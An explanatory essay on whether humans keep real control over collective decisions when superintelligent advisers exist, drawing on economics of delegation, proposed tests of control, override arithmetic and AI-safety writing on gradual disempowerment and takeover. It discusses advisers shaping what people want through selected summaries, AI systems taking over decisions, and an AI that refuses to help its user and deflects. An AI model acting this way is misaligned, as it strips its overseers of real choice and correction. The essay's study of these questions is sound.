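# Whether unaugmented humans can keep meaningful control over collective decisions once superintelligent advisers exist

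## Advisers, authority and what would count as control

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly all intellectual work, including judgement about policy and people. No such system exists yet. Most writing on the subject asks whether a superintelligence would do what people want. Even if it would, people with access to one would usually do well to take its advice, and it is unclear whether they would then be making the decisions that shape their societies or only approving them. The question is most acute for collective decisions, which a government, a board or an electorate makes on behalf of many people.

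In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the best public models succeed half the time at checkable tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). The same month, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

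Suppose a prime minister has a superintelligent adviser. She tells it what she wants for the country, and it recommends a budget, a response to a drought, and a position in treaty talks. In three years she has overridden it eleven times, and as far as anyone can judge, ten of those decisions turned out worse than its recommendations would have. She now signs what it sends her. No law requires her to, the cabinet still meets, and she could refuse at any time. People can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether she governs the country.

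The prime minister's AI is an adviser, which means it makes recommendations and someone else keeps the right to decide. An AI agent acts for itself, for instance by moving the money. The line blurs in practice, because a minister who approves a thousand recommendations a day is hard to distinguish from one who has handed over the job. Her AI is also aligned, meaning that it sincerely tries to do what its principal (the person or body it works for) wants. In *Ant Aligned Humans*, Conitzer illustrates alignment across a huge gap in ability by imagining humans aligned with ants. These humans would do what the ants want, as the ants understand it, which may differ a good deal from what humans think is best for ants. The prime minister is an unaugmented human, meaning that she has no implants, genetic changes or similar enhancements, and her mind has not been copied into a computer.

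The minister cannot restore the balance by hiring more civil servants, because a superintelligence outperforms the whole ministry. The LessWrong essay *On visions of a good future for humanity* describes a system more capable than entire firms and societies that could take over every key decision about the course of civilisation. An aligned adviser would not seize those decisions against its principal's wishes, but authority can shift without anyone seizing it. Economists described one way this happens well before modern AI.

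### Why a principal approves what she cannot judge

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their examples, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Similarly, a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. The people lower down know more, which is enough to give them real authority.

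Their model has a principal and a subordinate. (They call the subordinate an agent, but while the principal keeps the right to decide he is an adviser in the sense used here.) At least three projects are on offer, and at the outset they all look alike. At least one is so bad that an uninformed person would rather do nothing than pick blind. The principal's favourite project would bring her a profit of B. The subordinate has a favourite of his own, and if she accepts it she can expect αB, where α is a number above 0 and no greater than 1 that measures how far his choice suits her. Both then investigate. She learns the payoffs with probability E and he learns them with probability e. Leaving out wages, her expected payoff is

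E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of her own investigation. The first term covers the case in which she is informed and picks her favourite, whatever he recommends. In the second term she is uninformed, he is informed, and she approves his proposal. Approval is the rational choice, because it brings her αB on average, while doing nothing brings zero and picking blind brings an expected loss. She can always reverse him and has no reason to. He has the real authority and she has the formal kind.

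In the same model, she keeps trying to stay informed until the marginal cost of learning more equals B(1 − αe). If B is 100, for example, each extra percentage point of probability that she is informed is worth 1 to her when she has no useful subordinate. It is worth 0.28 when she has a subordinate who is informed 90% of the time and whose favourite option brings her 80% of B. If both figures are 99%, it is worth about 0.02.

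Aghion and Tirole were writing about firms, so applying their model to AI is an extrapolation. The more capable and better aligned the adviser, the less a sensible principal will bother to learn about her own decisions. In this model, alignment therefore speeds up the transfer of real authority. Overload and urgency do the same. Company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have no time left to do anything except approve it. In a firm, the principal at least gets extra initiative in return, since a subordinate who expects his proposals to survive works harder on them, but an AI adviser presumably needs no such encouragement.

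An uninformed principal still has some leverage. If some of the serious options would leave her worse off than doing nothing, she can withhold approval until the subordinate shows that his proposal is not one of them. This works only if she can verify the evidence herself, which is hard when the subordinate is a superintelligence. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) predicts that a superintelligent tier of government would gradually displace the human tier through routine functioning, as its better performance became apparent on more and more problems.

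Someone who loses real authority can still get what she wants. If α equals 1, an uninformed prime minister with an informed adviser gets exactly what she would have chosen had she known everything. People would disagree about whether this gives her perfect control or none.

### Four tests

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length often fail to establish what control is. They define it as the ability to choose goals that are achievable but not certain to come about anyway, and then achieve them reliably. They also distinguish the entity that sets the goals from the system that senses, decides and intervenes on its behalf. On this definition, the prime minister could be in control while understanding rather little, provided that she can keep setting and changing the goals. People dispute whether that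 is enough.

From here on, meaningful control means control that passes four tests: dependence, understanding, refusal and independence. The list is this report's own, though it overlaps with several published accounts. None of those discussed below contains it in this form.

Dependence means that different wishes would have led to a different outcome. If the prime minister cared more about equality and less about growth, for example, the budget would change. She fails this test if she would get the same budget whatever she cared about, even if she happens to like it.

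Understanding means that she knows what the option is, whom it would hurt and what it would rule out later. She need not follow the adviser's reasoning, just as a minister need not follow every equation in an economic forecast. A leader who signs a four-thousand-page treaty after reading a one-page summary is a borderline case of understanding, even when no AI is involved.

The refusal test requires that people be able to say no without intolerable consequences, because a veto that is too harmful to use is worth little. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a related point about whole societies in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

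People pass the independence test if their wishes came from somewhere other than the adviser. Without this test, an adviser could produce a wish, satisfy it, and look perfectly responsive under the dependence test. Nobody passes if the test is read strictly, because any decent adviser changes what people want just by telling them things they did not know. Deciding whether an adviser has informed a wish or created it is probably the hardest part of applying the list.

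All four come in degrees, and the answers depend on who wants control and over what. Chin and colleagues say of control in general that one group can have it while another has lost it, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. The prime minister might have control over whether to join an alliance but not over its clauses, or she might have control over everything while her citizens lack it.

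### How the tests compare with published accounts

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, from incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build good daily lives, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Disenfranchisement matters most for advisers, and is roughly what failing the dependence test would mean for humanity as a whole. People with food, friends and absorbing work could still be disenfranchised. But if an AI carried out a dictator's every whim, humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense, because one human would still be making the decisions, which is a reason to apply the four tests to the dictator's subjects too.

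Bales's analysis differs from the four tests in other ways. Bales assumes AI systems that seize power and have no concern for human flourishing, and sets aside the possibility that AI makes the world too complex for people to understand or shape. On this analysis, an AI that steered civilisation by shaping people's preferences would not strictly disenfranchise them, although it would raise similar issues. Under the independence test, it would be an outright loss of control. The four tests also miss domination. In a sense that Bales takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, and then mostly leaves aside, one party can dominate another merely by being able to control them illegitimately, even if it never does. The prime minister might pass all four tests and still be dominated by an adviser that could overrule her at will but never did.

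In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, defines meaningful human control by five properties of the AI system: comprehensibility, goal modification, behavioural boundaries, decision override and emergency shutdown. Comprehensibility is close to understanding, and override and shutdown are technical forms of refusal. None of the five corresponds to independence, since a system could have them all even if its user wanted only what it had taught her to want.

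Aguirre, who uses the list in a wider argument against building superintelligence, does not think the properties would survive a large enough gap in speed and depth of thought, even with perfect alignment. Aguirre illustrates this with a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of a rapidly expanding company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, more than sixteen days pass at the company. In Clark's (2025) retelling in *Import AI 435*, the staff mean well but end up bypassing the executive because the company cannot wait. The executive could still cancel any decision, but doing so would mean halting or undoing weeks of work. The refusal test therefore includes how much refusing would disrupt, as well as whether people have the power to refuse.

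The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted more than a human somewhere in the process. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain that a person "in the loop" may control nothing that matters because they lack the information or the options to affect the result. An example is an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to both the relevant moral reasons of humans and the relevant facts. Under the tracing condition, at least one human involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

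Tracking is a stricter form of dependence, and one of their examples shows why a good record does not establish it. An image classifier learned to separate wolves from huskies reliably, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The prime minister's adviser could likewise have been right for three years while responding to something that only correlated with her wishes, such as her approval ratings. She would find out only when the two called for different advice.

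Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition overlaps with the understanding test, and they also have something close to the independence test. They compare a system that no human properly understands and endorses to a brainwashed person, whose behaviour responds to someone else's reasons. They differ from the four tests on whose control counts. Their main concern is responsibility, so their conditions can hold even if the system ignores its operator, as long as it tracks the relevant reasons of some other human, such as a designer or a legislator. An adviser faithful to the engineers who built it could meet both conditions even if the prime minister played no part. They also hold that control does not require a human to act directly or at the last moment. That seems right, and it means that no longer drafting the budget does not by itself show that the prime minister has lost control.

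### A patient and a surgeon

People often take expert advice on grave matters, and medicine shows how the tests for control can disagree. One patient has a burst appendix, while another sees a surgeon about a scar and leaves wanting surgery on her nose, which she hadn't considered until the surgeon brought it up.

| Test | Burst appendix | New nose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dependence | Passes: the surgeon operates only with consent | Passes, for the same reason |
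| Understanding | Partly: the patient knows the aim and the danger, and cannot judge the technique | Passes: she has seen the pictures and knows the risks |
| Refusal | Fails: the patient may say no, and would probably die | Passes: saying no costs her nothing |
| Independence | Passes: the wish to live is the patient's own | Doubtful: the wish began in the consulting room |

The appendix patient is in control if control means getting what one wants, but not if it means having a real choice, so people can agree on every medical fact and still disagree about whether the patient is in control. The same problem arises in arguments about AI. In an exchange in *AI 161 Part 2*, a commentary posted on LessWrong, one writer doubts that a future under a "Nanny AI" is a central case of humans remaining in control, while another insists on a sharp distinction between losing control and delegating without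 losing it. Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "control", and saying which tests a given arrangement passes would settle that part. But whether an unaugmented prime minister could understand what she was signing, or refuse it without serious harm, is a question of fact.

The medical comparison also understates the principal's difficulties. A patient who doubts one surgeon can ask another, and medical boards staffed by people of similar ability investigate bad surgeons. A prime minister who doubts a superintelligence can get a second opinion of the same quality only from another superintelligence. She is also deciding for a whole country, whereas the patient is deciding about one body.

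## The argument that human choice shrinks to trivial matters

Many writers on superintelligence expect the prime minister's position to become normal for anybody with power. They think that an honest adviser, doing exactly what its user wants, would leave the user with very little of importance to decide. The adviser need not deceive anyone for this to happen. The user only has to want good results and notice what produces them. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

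1. The adviser judges better than its user in every domain that matters, including ones that people think of as their own, such as whom to trust and what they will later regret.
2. Following its advice serves the user's own aims better than following her own judgement.
3. A sensible user learns this from experience, and so overrides the adviser less and less.
4. The choices she keeps are those on which the adviser has nothing useful to recommend, because nothing hangs on the answer or because it is a matter of taste.

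If all four hold, she keeps formal authority over everything and real authority over the curtains.

Much of the argument follows from the definitions of superintelligence and alignment, which imply that the advice should usually be better than the user's own judgement at getting her what she wants, except where the adviser has misread her. People disagree more about whether a sensible user would stop overriding the advice, and about what she would have left to decide if she did.

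People may lose control even over matters of taste. *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (Scott Alexander, 2012), a short story posted on Alexander's blog, describes a magic earring that whispers advice to its wearer. The advice is not always the best possible, but it is always better than what the wearer would have come up with alone. At first the earring advises only on major decisions. Later it recommends bedtimes and breakfasts, and the breakfast turns out to be exactly what the wearer wanted without knowing it. Eventually it dictates individual muscle movements. A person's tastes are facts about her, and a good enough adviser could know them better than she does. On this version of the argument, she keeps only the choices she is indifferent about and those where the choosing is the point. One of Alexander's commenters compared the earring to a video-game walkthrough, which spoils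 the fun of working things out.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose that an adviser and a user each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions that have right answers. The adviser is right 99% of the time, the user is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 304 questions. On 297 of these the adviser is right and the user is wrong (0.99 × 0.30), and on the other 7 it is the other way round (0.01 × 0.70). So when they disagree, the adviser is right in 0.297/0.304, or 97.7%, of cases. If a is the adviser's accuracy and h is the human's, the general formula is

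a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

Better judgment helps a user less than one might expect. A user who is right 90% of the time is an excellent judge by ordinary standards, yet the adviser is still right in 91.7% of their disagreements. The prime minister's record of ten bad overrides out of eleven is almost exactly what such a user should expect.

The user wants to override only in the 7 cases where she is right, but she has to pick them out of 304. An override makes sense only if her reason for doubt is more than 42 times as likely to arise when the adviser is wrong as when it is right. For the 90% user, the figure is 11. A vague bad feeling is unlikely to be that reliable.

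The assumption of independent errors matters less than it seems. The adviser would be right in 96.8% of disagreements if it and the 70% user never made the same mistake, and in all of them if the user shared every one of the adviser's mistakes.

The sum also makes a bigger assumption, that the adviser is equally accurate on every subject. An adviser might be right 99% of the time overall but only 80% of the time about the user's family, while the user is right about her family 95% of the time. She would then be right in 83% of their disagreements about her family and should override the adviser freely on that subject. The argument's first premise rules out such exceptions on important matters, so a sum that assumes uniform accuracy cannot be evidence for that premise. The user also needs to know how accurate the adviser is, which may be hard for someone less capable than the adviser to judge.

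The sum gives every mistake the same weight. If wrongly saying yes is a hundred times as harmful as wrongly saying no, she should refuse a recommended yes that she disagrees with, even though it is probably correct. But a competent adviser would already have allowed for this difference in its recommendation, so refusing for this reason mainly helps people whose advisers answer questions too literally.

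Most importantly, the sum assumes an agreed right answer. Engineers can establish whether a bridge will carry a load, but there may be no right answer to whether a country should give up some growth for the sake of equality, and people don't agree on one. For that kind of question, "right 99% of the time" means nothing until someone defines "right". One possible definition is whatever the user is glad of afterwards, and Alexander uses regret in this way. In his story's records of 274 past wearers, they never regretted obeying and always regretted disobeying. This is the extreme case of the sum, in which the adviser is right 100% of the time and every override is a mistake. But after years of advice, what a person regrets depends partly on the adviser, so an absence of regret does not show that her wishes are still her own.

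### A rich owner asks for advice

Several writers have already told parts of the next story. The wearers in Alexander's story usually end up rich and much loved. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, by the research group AI Impacts, quotes a 2023 analogy by Ajeya Cotra in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss.) The child cannot tell from interviews and work trials which applicants have his interests at heart. Miller's *Jeeves Problem* describes owners of capital whose AI servants manage their affairs and might manipulate them.

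Suppose the heir has grown up and chosen well. He owns $40 billion in assets, and his superintelligent adviser is aligned with him. He starts by asking about investments, likes the results, and goes on to ask about other things.

| He asks | He still decides | Tests he still passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where to invest | How much risk to take, what to avoid on principle, how much to spend | All four |
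| Which companies to run | Which industries he cares about, how he wants staff treated | Dependence, refusal and independence; understanding only in outline |
| Whom to fund politically | Which causes to support | Dependence and refusal; understanding is thin and independence doubtful |
| What to say in public | Whether to speak, and what he is unwilling to say | Understanding and refusal; dependence is weak and independence doubtful |
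| What to want from the fortune | Whether to accept the answer, and details such as where to live | Understanding and refusal; independence fails, which empties dependence of meaning |

Plenty of rich people already take investment advice on these terms from human managers, and nobody says they have lost control of their lives.

Running companies is different because the owner has to work through managers, whose greater knowledge gives them much of the real authority. Beren (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that managers also care more about a firm than an investor with a hundred other holdings does, so ownership mostly protects against the worst abuses. Beren expects owners' control to weaken further when AI systems run the firms, since the systems would be faster, better informed and better coordinated than their human overseers. People could then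 keep nominal ownership long after losing practical power. An owner could close some of this gap by having his own adviser watch the managers, but he would then depend on the adviser to tell him what his companies were doing.

Company boards could also receive less information. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, model a chief executive who uses AI as a private adviser. Because the AI partly replaces the board's advice, the executive has less reason to share information with directors. Firms respond by making their boards less independent, which restores information sharing but weakens monitoring and entrenches the executive. Giving the board AI as well reduces some of these effects. The model is about today's kind of company rather than superintelligence, but the mechanism should get stronger as the private adviser improves.

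In politics, the owner might ask for a cleaner river. The adviser tells him to fund a candidate he dislikes in a district he has never visited, because her victory would change the balance of a committee. He knows what the money is for but cannot judge whether this is a good way to spend it. The appendix patient was in a similar position, except that the owner is spending his money to influence other people's politics. His having control does not give the voters in that district any. The adviser also tells him which causes his money could advance, and he will naturally start to care more about those.

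When an adviser writes its owner's public statements, they depend less on his convictions, because the best wording depends mostly on the audience. Two owners with opposite convictions who wanted the same bill to pass might get the same speech. Speaking in public is also one way people find out they are wrong. If the adviser writes the owner's words, his critics are replying to the adviser, and he may ask it to answer them too.

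In the last step he asks what he should want. The adviser might tell him, truthfully, that he would be happier giving most of the fortune to vaccine research and moving nearer to his sister. He can understand this advice and is free to refuse it. But if he comes to want these things because of the adviser's answer, his wishes are not independent of the adviser, and it is hard to say what it would mean for the outcome to depend on them. In Miller's version, the AI also has a motive to change what its owner wants. If pairs of owners and AIs compete, a pair may do better when the AI persuades its owner to consume less. An aligned adviser would presumably not trick him, but if he wanted both to stay ahead of his rivals and to buy a third yacht, it would have to decide how hard to press him on the conflict.

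The override arithmetic supports the earlier steps much better than the last one. How to clean a river at the lowest cost has a right answer, at least roughly, and the adviser's record on such questions is a good reason to follow it. That record does not show that the adviser is right about what the person it advises should want. To apply the arithmetic to the last step, a defender of the argument has to claim that questions about what to want also have right answers, and that the adviser can judge them more accurately than the person can, for instance by predicting what would satisfy him.

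The owner might also arrive there without ever asking. Another of Alexander's commenters proposed "Consequence Glasses", which make a suitable partner look more beautiful and a bad career move sound annoying. The wearer controls the glasses with a dial that runs from 0 to 1, so it never feels as though anyone else is in charge. The commenter found the glasses harder to dismiss than the earring, which is easy to refuse because it visibly makes the wearer's brain waste away. The earlier steps might affect the owner as the glasses would, since each good answer about means also changes which ends look attractive.

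### "One can always say no"

In the table, the owner passes the refusal test at every step. If he ignores his adviser about an investment, he loses some money and nothing else happens. Even by the arithmetic above, occasional refusals reduce accuracy only slightly. A user who is right 70% of the time on her own, and who overrode a random 5% of her disagreements with the adviser, would get about 97.5% of questions right, compared with 99% if she always obeyed.

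But a random veto gives her no control, because the result depends on a coin flip rather than on what she wants. To have control, she needs a reason to refuse a particular recommendation, and such reasons are harder to find the more the adviser outclasses her. The objection is correct that she keeps the right to refuse, but the argument's premises are about whether she would have grounds to use it.

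One commenter on the earring story suggested a rule for using the earring. He would wear it for a day or two a week and do as it said, but if it ever told him to do something and he could see no plausible rationale, he would take it off for a month. The rule leaves him most of the week to make his own decisions and has him refuse advice he can't make sense of. It might work well against the earring, which gives no reasons. But a superintelligent adviser could probably offer a plausible rationale for nearly any advice, good or bad, so the rule would rarely come into play. When it did, he would be rejecting the recommendations furthest beyond his own abilities, which may be the most valuable ones.

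Saying no to an AI adviser is harder in an organisation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, asks in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* what good human oversight does when the overseers do not understand what is happening, know they cannot make good decisions, and expect to lose their jobs if they argue with the AI or slow it down. An official in that position has a strong personal reason never to use a veto. A working off-switch would not guarantee human control either. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, a LessWrong post, describes eight routes from gradual to permanent disempowerment that are possible even if superhuman advisers are not scheming and the technical problem of shutting AI systems down has been solved. Some of these routes involve choices made by the people who control the off-switch.

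The objection is strongest when the user has heard everything the adviser knows and still refuses because she does not want the result. She is telling the adviser something about her aims, so her refusal cannot be counted as an error in the arithmetic. A faithful adviser would revise its recommendation. People who think that owners stay in charge by setting the goals rely on refusals of this kind.

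### Worse results or submission

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that people will face a catch-22 in which they can either insist on deciding and do worse, or submit to the AI. The argument rests on four assumptions. The first is that people have autonomy and no reward can make up for losing it. The second is that AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks. The third is that people will hand over more and more decisions, until deciding for oneself becomes illogical because it gives worse results. The fourth is that institutions will then come to prefer the machines' decisions and resist human ones. Krook also explicitly assumes that the AI acts in humanity's best interests.

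One of Krook's examples is a self-driving car. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. He then imagines a much more capable car that does everything it can to prevent harm. On a wet Sunday night, it might refuse to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party. Another example is conservatorship, in which a court hands a person's decisions to a guardian. The singer Britney Spears spent thirteen years under one, with her father controlling her money, her work and whether she could marry. Krook thinks life under a benevolent superintelligence would feel like this even if the AI improved everyone's finances and love lives.

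Spears could not dismiss her father, and the owner of the imaginary car cannot overrule it, but the prime minister can ignore her adviser. Both examples illustrate compulsion well, but they would apply to advice only if refusing it carried a penalty. Krook's assumption about institutions is meant to supply that penalty. For example, an insurer could charge more to cover people who ignore medical advice from an AI, or a bank could refuse to lend to a firm whose directors overrule theirs.

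Krook's assumptions are also in tension. If no reward can compensate for lost autonomy, then taking over people's decisions is not in their best interests, and an AI that served those interests would decline to do it. Alexander's earring comes close to declining. It first advises every wearer to take it off, though it never repeats a suggestion that a wearer has ignored. Krook could reply that people would hand over their decisions anyway, out of tiredness or convenience, and that an AI which forced them to keep deciding would not be respecting their autonomy either. That is a reasonable reply, but it means that people lose their autonomy by ignoring good advice rather than by following it.

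How many decisions a user would keep depends on how much she values deciding for herself. Suppose making a decision herself is worth v to her and a mistake causes a loss of s. If she errs 30% of the time and the adviser 1%, keeping the decision raises her expected loss by 0.29s. She should keep it only if v is greater than 0.29s, or equivalently if s is less than about 3.4 times v. If v is the same for every decision, she keeps the small ones and gives up the large ones, so even someone who enjoys deciding is left with trivial matters.

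The result changes if v grows with the stakes. Most people would mind having their marriage decided for them much more than having their toothpaste chosen. If v stays above 0.29s as the stakes rise, she keeps the important decisions and accepts worse results. Krook's claim about autonomy is, in effect, that v outweighs any possible s.

Others put v near zero. *Contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring*, a 2026 reply to the story, argues that people often treat effort and uncertainty as good in themselves when we only put up with them because we lack better advice. The writer takes stimulants for ADHD and does not feel less himself for getting help with starting tasks. He points out that the story never shows the earring changing what anyone values. A commenter answered that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied the moves of the chess program Stockfish, he would win more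 games but play less chess. They disagree about whether getting good results matters more in a life than making one's own choices, and better predictions would not settle that.

In collective decisions, the satisfaction of the person in charge should count for less. When the prime minister mishandles a drought, farmers bear most of the harm, so her own satisfaction in deciding should count for little. The relevant v is the value to citizens of living under decisions made by people. Some citizens may value that highly. Others would agree with a participant in another LessWrong discussion, who preferred to leave the big decisions to a good AI rather than to flawed human officials. He would not be making those decisions in either case, so he did not see why having humans make them should matter to him.

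### Whether control could be more than an illusion

That discussion, *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, also raises a problem for the refusals. The opening post contrasts two worlds with an aligned superintelligence. In the first, human control is an illusion because the AI understands people better than they understand themselves and can bring about whatever it wants, so it has in effect already settled their choices. Its designers might still give it the goal of preserving the experience of choosing. In the second, people keep control because they have confined the AI, learned to read its internal workings, or built it only to answer questions.

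Several replies to the post reject this choice. One imagines an AI that could manipulate people but does not want to. It carries out a person's wish in the spirit she intended, and perhaps asks whether she is sure before doing anything catastrophic. The original poster was not convinced, and could not see what "control" would mean if an AI could find a way, without coercion, to get people to ask for a universe full of paperclips.

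Prediction alone does not seem to remove control. Someone who knows that a friend will order coffee has not chosen the coffee for them. Control depends on whether the AI uses its predictions to select what people see and hear. But any adviser has to mention some considerations before others and leave most of them out, and a superintelligence might foresee which honest summary would lead to a yes and which to a no. Telling it not to manipulate anyone rules out lies and tricks, but it still has to choose between honest summaries. This seems to be the best argument that human control would be an illusion, and it applies even to an adviser with excellent intentions.

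Another reply offers a partial way out, which its writer calls slack. At one extreme is an AI that cares about everything. If it were even slightly better for a person to sip water at 10:04:22 than at 10:04:25, the AI would arrange her surroundings so that she sipped at the earlier time. At the other extreme is an AI with no preferences beyond a narrow task. An AI in between could predict a person's choice without acting on the prediction, because its preferences left that choice to her. Its summaries would still influence her, but the AI would not choose them to produce a particular decision. Dependence and independence could then both hold to a useful degree. Nobody in the thread explains how to build such an AI or how a user could tell that she had one.

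Restricting the AI to answering questions helps less than it may seem to. In another thread, *Help clear something up for me*, a commenter notes that a superintelligence that only answers questions would not act on its own, but that any agent using it would in effect become a superintelligence with agency. This applies to the owner and his adviser. The owner carries out the plans, but he may not have thought of any of them.

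### From one owner to a whole society

AI Impacts states the argument for humanity as a whole, in five steps. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions. People therefore let them make most decisions where competence matters. The systems can also take over decisions that nobody meant to give them, because they are good at manipulating situations. If AI systems make most decisions, people lose control of the future, and a future that people do not control will be bad by human values.

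If the advisers are aligned, the step about manipulation no longer applies, but the argument still supports the conclusion that people would lose control, because voluntary delegation is enough. The claim that the future would then be bad is less secure, since people might lose control and still be well looked after. As the commenter on passive superintelligence also observes, one can be aligned with the interests of an infant or a pet that controls nothing.

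Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Mowshowitz quotes at length and largely endorses. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve human preferences fairly well, but not automatically. People keep these systems in line partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. AI systems may also pursue existing incentives more effectively, including those already bad for people. Failures in one system spread to others, for example when companies that have replaced their workers use their wealth to change the law. The paper argues that people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to secure even their own survival.

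This version of the argument does not assume a sensible user, as the third premise does. Someone who distrusts her adviser and keeps overriding it loses ground to people who delegate, so the outcome is the same whether or not anyone is persuaded. Mowshowitz adds that owners would increasingly let their AI systems run without direct control, because those who insisted on control would lose to those who did not. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, compares the process to the decline of monarchs, who began by owning everything and ended up as figureheads. How well this applies to states depends on how much competition they face.

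Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, suspects that these paths still rely on misaligned AI. His suspicion has some merit, because people who would hate to lose their influence can ask aligned advisers how to keep it. An adviser that foresaw the loss and didn't warn them would be serving them badly. But each adviser serves its own principal. It might truthfully tell a company director that everyone would be better off if all firms kept humans in charge, and that her firm should automate anyway because the others will.

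AI Impacts lists a counterargument to its own case, that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many decisions in carrying out their will. A driver using navigation software, for example, still decides where to go, although the software chooses every turn. Existing software gives this counterargument only limited support, however, because most of it is superior only within a narrow task and gets its objective from a person, whereas the rich owner's last question was about the objective itself.

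## The argument that people stay in charge by setting the goals

If superintelligent advice works like a driver's navigation software, the counterargument from AI Impacts holds, and people who set the goals stay in control however little they contribute to achieving them. On this view, the rich owner in the last section gave up nothing important when he stopped picking his own investments.

There is a good argument that people stay in charge by setting the goals, even when advisers design the plans. Suppose a prime minister must choose between saving the farms and saving the rivers in a drought, and any plan will save exactly one of them. When she designs the plan herself, it saves the one she chose 60% of the time, so changing her mind from farms to rivers raises the rivers' chance of survival from 40% to 60%. When her adviser designs a plan that works 99% of the time, the same change of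 mind raises it from 1% to 99%. Her choice now makes almost five times as much difference, although she does less of the work. Delegation has increased her control, both by the dependence test and by Chin and colleagues' definition of control as reliably achieving the goals one has chosen.

Tom Davidson makes this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He says that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so handing decisions to aligned AI could increase their effective control, and refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. He expects people to do almost none of the work or decision-making and is content with that, as long as the decisions are good for people or are what they would have wanted. Only the second condition concerns control, because a kind guardian who ignored everyone's wishes might still meet the first.

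The drought example is easy in one respect, because the prime minister has only two possible ends and can name both in advance. The driver can also name her destination in advance, and she will notice if she arrives somewhere else. Whether people could govern by setting goals depends largely on how often they can name their political goals in advance and tell whether they have reached them.

### Owners who would see it coming

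In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that powerful people would not lose their power by accident if each had an AI aligned with them personally. They could ask it where a proposed way of running a government or a company would lead, and they would choose something else if it predicted that people would end up with no power. Greenblatt finds it hard to believe that very powerful people would never ask. He also thinks most people who run an organisation are too shrewd to tell an AI to serve the organisation's mission even against their own wishes.

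This can work without anyone acting for the common good, because shareholders and directors want to keep their own power and will vote for arrangements that preserve it. David Krueger, a co-author of the paper, doubts that they could adopt such arrangements and stay competitive. Greenblatt thinks that a person with a capable, aligned AI would do better to let it make all her decisions than to take its advice. He doesn't object to handing over decisions, because "the question is who ultimately gets to spend the profits".

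This directly answers the claim that only trivial choices would remain. Deciding what to do with a large share of the world's wealth would not be trivial, even for someone who had made no other decision in years.

Davidson argues that if AI systems do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, competition from cheap copies might push those wages down to what the systems cost to run, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax their earnings. One commenter objected that some AI systems would earn more than they cost to run and reinvest the difference, as successful companies do. Davidson agreed that wages would probably not fall all the way to running costs, but he expects them to come close.

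Davidson also denies that competition would force owners to give up their property, because an owner can keep pace with rivals by letting his AI agents make as much money as possible without supervision. The owner keeps the money even though he has no say in how they make it. In Davidson's most extreme case, the owners sit in a bunker or exist as brain scans while their agents compete above ground, and the owners later take control of whatever the agents have won.

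Greenblatt and Davidson both defend the claim that *some* people would keep power. Greenblatt does not think his argument should reassure a typical person. Davidson expects power to concentrate among those who own capital or hold high office. He guesses that scenarios where everyone loses power even though alignment is solved are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

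The argument also depends on the advisers giving warning. A reply to Greenblatt describes an AI that politely confirms that its user is losing power and says that the remedy is massive reform of the government. The AI then says it cannot help with that, because destabilising the government is illegal and government-aligned overseers are watching, and offers mental health advice instead. Such an AI is not fully aligned with its user, but AI sold to the public may well be like this.

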